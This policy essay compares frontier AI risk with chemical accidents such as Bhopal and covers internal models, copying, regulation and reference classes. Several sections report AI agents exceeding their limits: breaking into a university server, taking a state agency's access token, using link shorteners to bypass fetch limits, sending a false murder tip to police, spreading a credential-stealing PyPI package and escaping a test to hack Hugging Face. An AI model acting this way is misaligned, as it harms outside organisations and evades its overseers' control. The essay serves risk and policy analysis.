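Comparing people near Bhopal with people elsewhere would have been misleading, because a city differs from the countryside in many ways. Comparing people born in 1985 with older people would have had a similar problem. The researchers therefore combined the two comparisons, a method called difference-in-differences:

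effect = (born in 1985 − born earlier, near Bhopal) − (born in 1985 − born earlier, far from Bhopal)

"Near" meant within 100 km, and "earlier" meant between 1960 and 1974. As a check, the study made the same comparison for people born from 1986 to 1990, whose mothers became pregnant after the leak.

Men born near Bhopal in 1985 were 2.1 percentage points more likely to report having cancer, about eight times the usual risk. Among those who had never moved house, the difference was 6.2 points, about 27 times the usual risk. Men born near Bhopal that year were also 1 point more likely to be out of work because of disability or illness, and had about two years less schooling.

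The disability result is the most convincing of these because the effect doubled within 50 km of the plant, though only 46 men in the sample were out of work because of a disability. The cancer result is fragile because only 17 of the 7,031 men reported having cancer, so a few cases could change it completely. The schooling result is puzzling because the effect appeared when the researchers set the cutoff at 75 or 100 km but not at shorter distances, where there had been more gas.

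McCord and colleagues also conclude that the disaster affected people up to 100 km away, whereas officials had treated only people within 4.5 km as exposed. The 100 km figure is hard to accept on present evidence. They chose it after looking at patterns in the same survey, including a fall in the share of boys among births near Bhopal, from 64% in 1981–84 to 60% in 1985. But the sample had only 1,260 births over those five years, all to mothers aged about 20 or younger, because the survey did not interview women over 49. If about 250 of the births were in 1985, a four-point change could easily be chance. A wind of 2 metres a second would also have taken 14 hours to carry the gas 100 km. By then, if the cloud had kept growing in both directions, the concentration would have been about 0.006 ppm, a twentieth of the strictest danger level.

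Other weaknesses could have hidden real harm. Roughly a third of people born in 1985 were conceived after the leak, and some of the most badly affected babies may have died before anyone could survey them. Earlier studies found that miscarriages were about four times as common after the leak. The evidence of harm before birth is therefore strong close to the plant but weak at 100 km.

### Copies do not get weaker

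Software has no equivalent of the table of distances, because a copy of a program works as well on the thousandth machine as on the first. A fault in an AI model can also appear wherever people use that model.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1% chance of a particular serious fault in any year. If every firm uses a different model and the faults are independent, about ten firms will be affected in a typical year, and 50 would be extraordinary. If they all use the same model in the same way, no firm is affected in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 are affected together in the other year. Both cases average ten affected firms a year, but only the second can overwhelm the people who would normally help.

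Real models fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests of Claude Mythos 5 by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Copies of one model, given the same kind of task, thus misbehaved about a fifth of the time, which is far from always but far too often for the incidents to be unrelated accidents.

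Differences in what users let an AI agent do limit how far the harm from a fault can spread, much as dilution in clean air limits the reach of a toxic gas. An agent that can only read a firm's documents cannot transfer the firm's money, even if the same agent is emptying accounts at a bank.

### What Claude did on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

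In the most elaborate case, a model called Claude Mythos Preview was working on an ordinary scientific task and could not reach a tool it needed on a university's website, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token (a digital pass) from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee.

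The case that attracted the most attention involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip. It claimed a sighting of "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

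Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It had been reviewing old test records since July but had started with the cybersecurity tests, which seemed riskier, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or on 8 October by its own.

The harm was very small. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Novaknown also reports that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. This is plausible for the cases outsiders know about, but few people can check the claim because the company did not name most of the organisations,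 partly at their request.

Anthropic explains most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. That tendency isn't tied to one place. One model got into a university server this way, and another got into a state database. If the murder tip had looked slightly more credible, detectives might have spent days on it.

### Are AI accidents local?

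In a discussion of arms races in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect the effects of AI accidents to be felt "primarily locally". They argue that if a government lets companies adopt AI carelessly, most of the damage will fall on its own country, so it has little reason to compete with other countries by lowering its standards. They compare this with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and many turned against nuclear power because the effects of reactor accidents were felt close to home.

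Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar effect among self-driving car companies, and they believe safety records partly explain how Waymo and Cruise fared. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and prepared to close.

The argument works well for cars, because a car can only hit someone on the street where it is driving. It also holds for the Philadelphia case, in which an American company bothered an American police department, but it fits other cases less well. Bot Mutiny cites the news site TechCrunch, which compared Anthropic's cases with ones in which OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including some run by the Australian government. Australian voters cannot change the rules OpenAI follows at home, just as the Dutch could not inspect the Sandoz warehouse. Even the nuclear comparison has an exception, since fallout from the Chernobyl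 reactor crossed much of Europe in 1986.

Bhopal also complicates the argument that local harm makes an operator careful, because that holds only if the people harmed can make the operator pay. The damage was very local, but it fell on poor people living near the plant, and the American parent company's share price rose when the settlement was announced.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the main defences belong downstream of the model, in the systems and people its outputs reach. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They expect the same defences to protect against models that act against their developers' intentions.

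The October cases partly support them. A police spam filter stopped the false tip, while none of the safeguards Anthropic had at the time did. But a more serious incident earlier in the year showed how uneven such defences are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were meant to attack a simulated network with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. One outside partner had built all four tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic.

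In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties installed it. According to Virtualization Review (2026), one was a security company that routinely installed packages to scan them for malware. When its scanner ran the package, the code stole the company's login details, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. The attack got in through the company's own defence against malware. PyPI's security systems worked better and removed the package automatically.

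Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It points out that the models kept to the exercise they were given, never hid what they did and never worked with other agents. The tests also ran without the safeguards on the company's public models. These are good reasons not to expect the same from a customer's chatbot, but they are less reassuring about the model itself. When Anthropic altered the record of the PyPI case to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them.

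### Reach without severity

So far the AI accidents with the longest reach have done far less damage than chemical accidents with a short one.

| Event | Reach | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gas leak at Bhopal | About 7 km | Thousands of deaths |
| Sacramento River spill | 40 miles of river | Seven people in hospital, and most life in the river killed |
| False tip to the police | Any website with a form | One unread email |
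| Malicious package on PyPI | 15 third parties, wherever they were | Break-in at one company |

How much harm an AI accident does depends largely on what the system can reach. An AI that gets into a university's server might expose some research data, while one that gets into a chemical plant's controls could release a gas. The gas would spread no further than if a worker had opened the valve. But the same fault in the AI could open valves at several plants on the same night, which no single careless worker could do. None of the incidents Anthropic has described came close to this. Plants can prevent it by keeping their safety controls off the internet.

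### Calling it back

Nobody could recover the gas that escaped at Bhopal, but a developer can often stop a model that runs on its own computers and change every copy there at once. After the October cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about whether the tools would block new workarounds a model might find.

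A shut-off is only useful once someone knows there is a problem. The fourth of the cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

The time it takes to detect an AI accident may limit its harm, as the size of the tank limits the harm from a gas leak. An agent that submitted one false form an hour would submit 24 if someone noticed after a day, and 1,728 if nobody noticed for 72 days. At Bhopal, the tank released nearly all the gas it was going to release within about two hours, regardless of when anyone noticed the leak.

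Stopping the software also does not undo what it has already done. Removing the package from PyPI prevented new downloads but did not delete the copies people had installed, and a stolen password keeps working until its owner changes it.

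## Are unreleased AI models like hazardous intermediates?

If frontier AI has an equivalent of MIC, it is probably a model that its developer has built but not released. On this analogy, both are more dangerous than the product sold, both stay at the producer's site, and rules aimed at products or their users can miss both. The analogy does not fit every unreleased model. Being unfinished does not make a cheaper version of a model already on sale more dangerous, for example. The analogy could fit a model that is stronger than anything on sale, or one that runs without the public version's safeguards.

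### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) adds some public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Other developers presumably also have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones, since every model exists before its release, but less is known about the size of the gap.

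The best measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) scored Anthropic's internal and public models on an index of capability. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* calculated from METR's chart that the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average between late February and late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the real lead was larger if a few researchers had it earlier.

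A company's lead over its own products depends on how fast its models improve and how long it holds them back:

lead = rate of improvement × delay before release

If models improve by 20 points a year, a 5-point lead means a three-month delay. If the rate doubles and the delay stays the same, the lead grows to 10 points. The rate may already have doubled, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

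The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects the delay to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he points out that a public release requires safeguards, legal work and training for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. A company racing to automate AI research might therefore not bother with a release. However, Anthropic has huge spending commitments, and a model it does not sell brings in no money directly.

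Developers already use AI heavily to build AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. He also described Claude as having a "very active role in designing the next Claude". A model is most like a chemical intermediate when it is used this way, because the company is using it to make the products it sells.

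### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code will not remove them, and organisations have to switch to methods based on different mathematics.

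The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards several years from now, but will now do so by the middle of 2027.

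The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are, and both companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The companies are also bringing forward a large migration by years, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the weaknesses were minor.

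The findings are good evidence for the first part of the analogy. An ability that could affect almost everyone online appeared in models that no customer could use. It did no known harm, and finding the weaknesses early gave defenders time to act. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It published both attacks, neither of which affected any system in use.

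A cryptographic finding may be easier to steal than the model that produced it, because a method of attack might fit in a few pages, while a frontier model's weights fill a lot of storage. Keeping the finding secret also gives only temporary protection, because the weaknesses already exist and another laboratory could find them. By contrast, locking up a tank of MIC protects the neighbours for as long as the lock holds, whatever chemists elsewhere discover.

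### Three routes to harm before release

| Route | What could happen | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights | An outsider copies a model and runs it without safeguards | Argued for |
| Misuse by insiders | An employee uses an internal model to do harm | Argued for |
| Unintended action | A model damages or breaks into systems while doing a task | Has happened |

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls the hack inadvertent and reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models. Anthropic's October report described further unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Companies also have gaps in their monitoring of internal agents, so they may not notice every case quickly.

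*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of someone stealing an advanced model during development and using it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also recommends a rule from nuclear law, under which an operator remains liable for harm by third parties if its own security was inadequate. Such a rule would give an AI developer a financial reason to protect a model long before it had any customers.

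Misuse by insiders is plausible because employees often face fewer restrictions than customers. Kwon and Casper report that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request. An employee could direct one towards something harmful, either deliberately or through careless instructions. An internal version can therefore be more dangerous than the public one even if it is no more capable.

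### Does the analogy survive a closer look?

A plant uses up MIC when it makes carbaryl, but a model remains after it is used. The original stays on the company's computers even after it has written the code for its successor or the company has adapted it for sale. A developer can therefore build up a collection of dangerous models over the years, although an old one matters less once other people have models just as good.

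Copying also reverses the usual advice about storage. Dividing a chemical among ten sites cuts the worst single loss to a tenth, but ten sites that hold the same weights each hold the whole model. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of getting into any one site. With one site, the chance that they get the model is 1% a year, and with ten it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The owner may not even notice, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place.

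A plant is safer if it stores less MIC, and it can still make carbaryl. A developer can't keep a tenth of a model, and deleting the whole model gives up everything it could have done, including finding weaknesses for defenders to fix. But the developer can reduce how much it uses the model. The risk of theft depends mostly on how many places have a copy, and the risk of unintended actions depends mostly on how many agents are running and what they can reach. A company could keep one well-guarded copy for research and run very few agents on it.

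The analogy also weakens if the public model is nearly as capable as the internal one, because a thief or a reckless employee then gains little from the internal one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), think that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the newest. That is hard to reconcile with the "far more powerful" models that Mills's sources describe. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Brinton's comparison stops in September, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An average score can also hide the most important differences, since a model that is only slightly better overall could still be the first to find a flaw in a widely used cipher.

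When a public model has a dangerous ability, customers receive the danger along with the product, as they do with ammonium nitrate. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The danger to the public then depends largely on the restrictions, because a user who gets past a public model's safeguards may reach abilities that the company meant to withhold. A gardener can't release MIC from a bag of carbaryl in the same way, since the bag contains none.

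Finally, a developer has to run a model before it can know whether to release it. Suppose a model commits a serious fault in a fraction p of its tasks, independently each time. The chance that it completes n tasks without a fault is

P(no faults) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A manufacturer can find out whether carbaryl is safe without storing 42 tonnes of MIC, but a developer has to run a model to measure how often it commits a fault. To show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 tasks without a fault. If the true rate is one in 1,000, those tasks will produce three faults on average. Those faults are acceptable in a sealed test, but Anthropic's models have broken into real systems when a test turned out to be connected to the internet.

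Testing a model is a form of internal use, so a ban on all internal use before release would force companies to release untested models. A rule could instead allow isolated tests but restrict a company's use of a new model for its own work. This distinction would be hard to enforce, because a developer that uses a model to write useful code also learns how well the model works.

### What would inherently safer design mean?

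The four strategies for chemical plants (substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify) all have some equivalent for AI, though none works as well as DuPont's process did for MIC.

For a developer, substitution could mean using a weaker or better-tested model for its own work. Brinton would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel proposes a narrower rule, under which a model must have been in public use for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. The company could take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Patel argues that if a company's monitoring is too weak for a public release, the company should not rely on it while the model builds a more powerful one.

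This proposal makes more sense for AI than for chemicals, because the public version of a model would have safeguards and millions of users may find faults that the developer missed. Requiring Union Carbide to sell MIC to gardeners for 90 days before making carbaryl from it would have endangered the public. Patel's argument is convincing about a model that might sabotage its successor, since that danger is greatest inside the company. It is less convincing about misuse, because a company can reasonably trust its own vetted researchers with a model that some members of the public would use to attack a hospital.

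Minimising would mean fewer copies, fewer agents and fewer people with access. It could also mean holding a model for less time before release, but that would leave less time to test it thoroughly.

Moderating could mean cutting off a model's internet access or limiting what it can change. Such limits are useful, but a manager in a hurry can lift them, just as the managers at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration. Training a model without the dangerous knowledge, for example by leaving out texts on how to make pathogens, would be more permanent. This would probably do little about cryptography, where the danger seems to come from general skill at mathematics.

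Simplifying is perhaps the most neglected of the four. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems in which a model can call on other models, change the code they depend on and start training runs. A check at any one point can miss the combined effect of these actions. A developer could separate these jobs, so that a model that writes training code can't also start a training run, but the developer would lose some of the speed that makes internal agents valuable.

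### What the law requires

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. Whether a law applies to an unreleased model can therefore depend on how a court interprets "deploy".

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws as they stood in January 2026.

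| Law | What it requires for internal use | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from internal use, send the state a confidential summary every quarter and report critical incidents within 15 days | It does not define "extensive" internal use, and nobody checks the summaries independently |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a duty to register | Registration identifies developers, not their internal models |
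| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that sign the code must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents | The detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market |

The two American state laws therefore cover internal models, which a pure product law would not. A developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. But if the law does not define whether that means use by ten employees or 1,000, the developer will probably decide for itself. The public also learns less than the regulator, because both states require public reports only when a model is released.

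The European position is less certain. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Kwon and Casper think this includes most models that a developer uses in its own operations, though the boundaries remain untested. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial development should not qualify. Requiring the detailed report only at release resembles REACH's lighter duties for chemical intermediates, but for chemicals Europe also has the Seveso Directive.

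Internal models can also change faster than companies report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though the company classed each change as too small to report. A quarterly summary would eventually mention the system, but the regulator would get the company's description, not the test results.

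The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, shows how a rule written for products can miss an internal model. The bill would let officials request a developer's code, data and weights, and would bar the developer from deploying its model if it refused. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that never planned a release. Officials would also need to know that the model existed before they could ask for it.

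### What the companies have promised

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The company will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

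A waiting period may slow research less than it seems, because staff can keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock used a computer model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures depend on a very uncertain forecast. A 14-day wait is still useful if the company spends it looking for faults, but it is a short time to find rare ones.

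Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A pause in release would let the internal models get further ahead of the public ones, whereas a delay in training holds the internal models back. Ortutay's version seems more likely, because the company's statement to Mills also mentioned a delay in training.

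In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The US government also has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) calls these tests "pre-deployment evaluations". If "deployment" means release, a company could use a model internally for months before the government tested it.

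Outside evaluators can see more of a company's work, but only with its permission. Anthropic gave METR a lot of access for its study of AI research at the company, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Because of the redactions, other researchers cannot examine much of the evidence on how much AI is speeding up the company's work.

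## Does frontier AI fit the mixed class better than either pure type?

A technology belongs to the mixed class if people use it almost everywhere but its worst accidents can start at a single site. Frontier AI meets the first half of this definition, at least once a developer releases a model. The second half is harder to judge because no AI accident has been anywhere near as severe as Bhopal.

### Four technologies compared

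The table applies the same six criteria to each technology.

| | Electricity | Nuclear reactors | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How widely do people use it? | Almost everywhere | A small number of operators run them | Almost everywhere | Widely after release, but only inside the developer before it |
| How many sites could cause the worst case? | Anywhere with wiring | A few hundred | Plants and stores with large stocks | A handful of developers, or anyone with suitable computers if the weights are public |
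| Does the worst case need wide adoption? | No, but one accident does little harm | No | No | Not if it starts at the developer, but a fault shared by many customers does |
| Is the ordinary product hazardous? | Slightly | No more than other electricity | Usually slightly, but ammonium nitrate can explode | Usually slightly, but more so if a released model has dangerous abilities |
| How far does the harm spread? | Usually one building | A region, sometimes several countries | A few kilometres by air, much further by river | Anywhere with a connection |
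| Can someone copy the hazard? | No | No | No | Yes |

The best evidence on whether harm depends on adoption is the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped a closed test environment. The agent was using two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said it was responsible. The incident shows that an AI developer can harm outsiders with a model that has no customers, but not that such harm could be catastrophic.

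Frontier AI matches chemicals on more rows than it does electricity or reactors, but counting rows is a poor way to decide because anyone could add rows that favour their answer. The first two rows matter most to a regulator because they determine whether it should watch users, producers or both.

### AI as a diffuse technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this answer. Their argument from slow diffusion is about how quickly AI affects society, but they also make one about the number of sites. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that many organisations already publish their complete code, data and training methods. Even the most expensive training costs little by the standards of a national government, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. If they are right, the apparent concentration of frontier AI is temporary,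 and a regulator that licenses today's few developers will soon oversee only a small part of the problem.

They also doubt that AI creates many new hazards. A terrorist might use a model to help make a biological weapon, but he could also use the internet. Restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hinders him in both cases.

The argument about costs is strong for any particular ability, since what only one company's model can do today may be common in a few years. It is weaker for the frontier itself, because the next ability will probably also appear first at one or two developers. An ability can therefore change class over time. It is concentrated while one developer has it, mixed once that developer sells access, and close to diffuse once anyone can download a model with it. The concentrated period may be short, but defenders most need a warning then, because they have not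 yet seen the ability.

### AI as a concentrated hazard

Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and consider nuclear energy the most direct parallel. They liken a takeover by misaligned AI to a reactor meltdown, since either could do more damage than any company could pay for. A 1957 American law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the insurance available to the industry, which helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage. They also cite research that found that the way Japan governed nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. They fear that AI companies could do the same with models they use internally.

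The nuclear comparison explains why a government might want inspectors at a developer before anything goes wrong, but it leaves out most of what the public does with AI. People use AI models directly, whereas they use only the electricity from a reactor. Kierans and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also discuss the separate risks of using AI in hiring, policing and schools. Their position is therefore closer to the mixed answer than the nuclear comparison suggests.

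### AI as a mixed technology

The view that frontier AI fits the mixed class best is inferred from the chemical record and recent AI incidents, and it seems to have no prominent defender. The closest published comparison is *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), from the newsletter Changing Lanes. It argues that some AI systems might be like mustard gas, which nobody should make, others like dynamite, which is equally useful to builders and assassins, and others like leaded petrol, a useful product that harms the public while its makers dismiss the warnings. All three are finished products, so the comparison does not cover accidents at the factory.

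Exhaust from leaded petrol spread lead wherever people drove for about five decades, damaging children's brains. The total harm may well have exceeded that of all the chemical industry's explosions and gas leaks combined. A technology can have dangerous sites and still do most of its damage through ordinary use, so accepting the mixed answer is no reason to neglect the everyday harms of AI, such as biased hiring tools.

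Evidence already supports both halves of the mixed answer. Millions of people use AI products whose individual failures are mostly small, and single developers have harmed outsiders with models they had not released. The argument is weakest on the size of the worst case, because engineers could calculate how much gas a tank of MIC would release, but nobody can calculate the most harm a model could do.

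### AI as something new

People who expect superintelligent AI often say that no earlier technology resembles it. To some extent, AI systems already make plans, look for ways around a barrier and help design their successors, unlike electricity, reactors and chemicals. Anyone with a model's weights can also copy it. A tank of MIC was dangerous in one way that chemists could describe, whereas a general-purpose model may have dangerous abilities that its developer has not discovered.

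These differences are real, and the last row of the table shows one of them, but a new technology can still share particular features with old ones. For example, the fact that AI models can be copied undermines the advice to divide a hazard among several sites, but the advice to repair an alarm before relying on it still applies.

### Is there a reference class for AI risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a more technical objection to comparisons of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Car insurers estimate risk from past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts partly from theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how impacts become rarer as size increases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for human extinction caused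 by AI, which they call "an event like no other". They consider accidents that killed many people as a reference class but reject it, because such accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasting experts. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting experts put it at practically zero. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

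Combining several reference classes does not solve the problem. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried this in *AI Reference Classes* and got a chance of extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff thought the exercise still gave a non-speculative reason for concern. It may, but the highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the range is little help in setting a budget.

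The objection is right about probabilities, and the chemical industry's history supports it. Before 1984 the explosions at Oppau and Texas City had each killed roughly 500 people, but no gas leak from a factory had killed thousands. Anyone who estimated the risk at Bhopal from past leaks would probably have put it far too low.

But past cases can also reveal the chain of causes that leads from an ordinary fault to a disaster. The auditors who visited Bhopal in 1982 didn't need to estimate a probability to see that valves leaked and that workers cleaned filters without slip blinds. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this use of history when they say that past catastrophes can offer "qualitative insights". They also rely on it when they compare AI with electricity and call nuclear power the right analogy for AI accidents.

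Anyone who borrows a mechanism from another industry has to check that each step holds in the new one. At Bhopal the hazard was at the producer's site before there was a product, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that this can also be true of AI. But DuPont's remedy of keeping almost no MIC has no direct equivalent for a model. Finding that a mechanism does not carry over is also useful, because it rules out a remedy that might have seemed sensible.

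Knowing how an accident could happen doesn't establish how much a precaution is worth. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least one percentage point, and nobody could demonstrate that for AI. A rule that costs $10 million a year has to lower the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Evidence of a plausible mechanism is therefore a much better argument for cheap rules than for expensive ones.

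Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Is Bhopal too extreme to be a fair comparison?

Bhopal was the chemical industry's worst accident, so a critic could say that we can learn little from it about chemicals, let alone AI. This objection is stronger against some uses of the case than others.

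Without Bhopal, chemicals would still be a mixed technology, but their worst case would be perhaps a tenth as deadly. The list of chemical disasters would still include Texas City, Beirut and Tianjin. Each killed more than 150 people, far more than an accident with household wiring, and each began on a single ship or in a single warehouse.

The objection is stronger against conclusions about causes, since other plants may have had Bhopal's faults without a disaster. The Institute plant and the fertiliser stores that burned without exploding are a useful check, because some of the same dangers were present there and the outcome was different.

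The objection is strongest against anyone who cites Bhopal as evidence that AI could kill thousands of people. An accident with MIC cannot establish that. The evidence has to come from AI systems themselves, such as tests of what they can do and which equipment they can access.

### What each answer means for policy

| Answer | Main policy | Cost of being wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffuse | Rules for uses, and better defences for likely targets | Nobody is watching when an accident starts at a developer |
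| Concentrated | Licences or inspections for developers | Everyday harms continue, and a few companies gain power |
| Mixed | Rules for both | Companies bear some unnecessary costs |
| None of these | Evidence-gathering, with emergency powers in reserve | Officials act too late, or act without clear standards |

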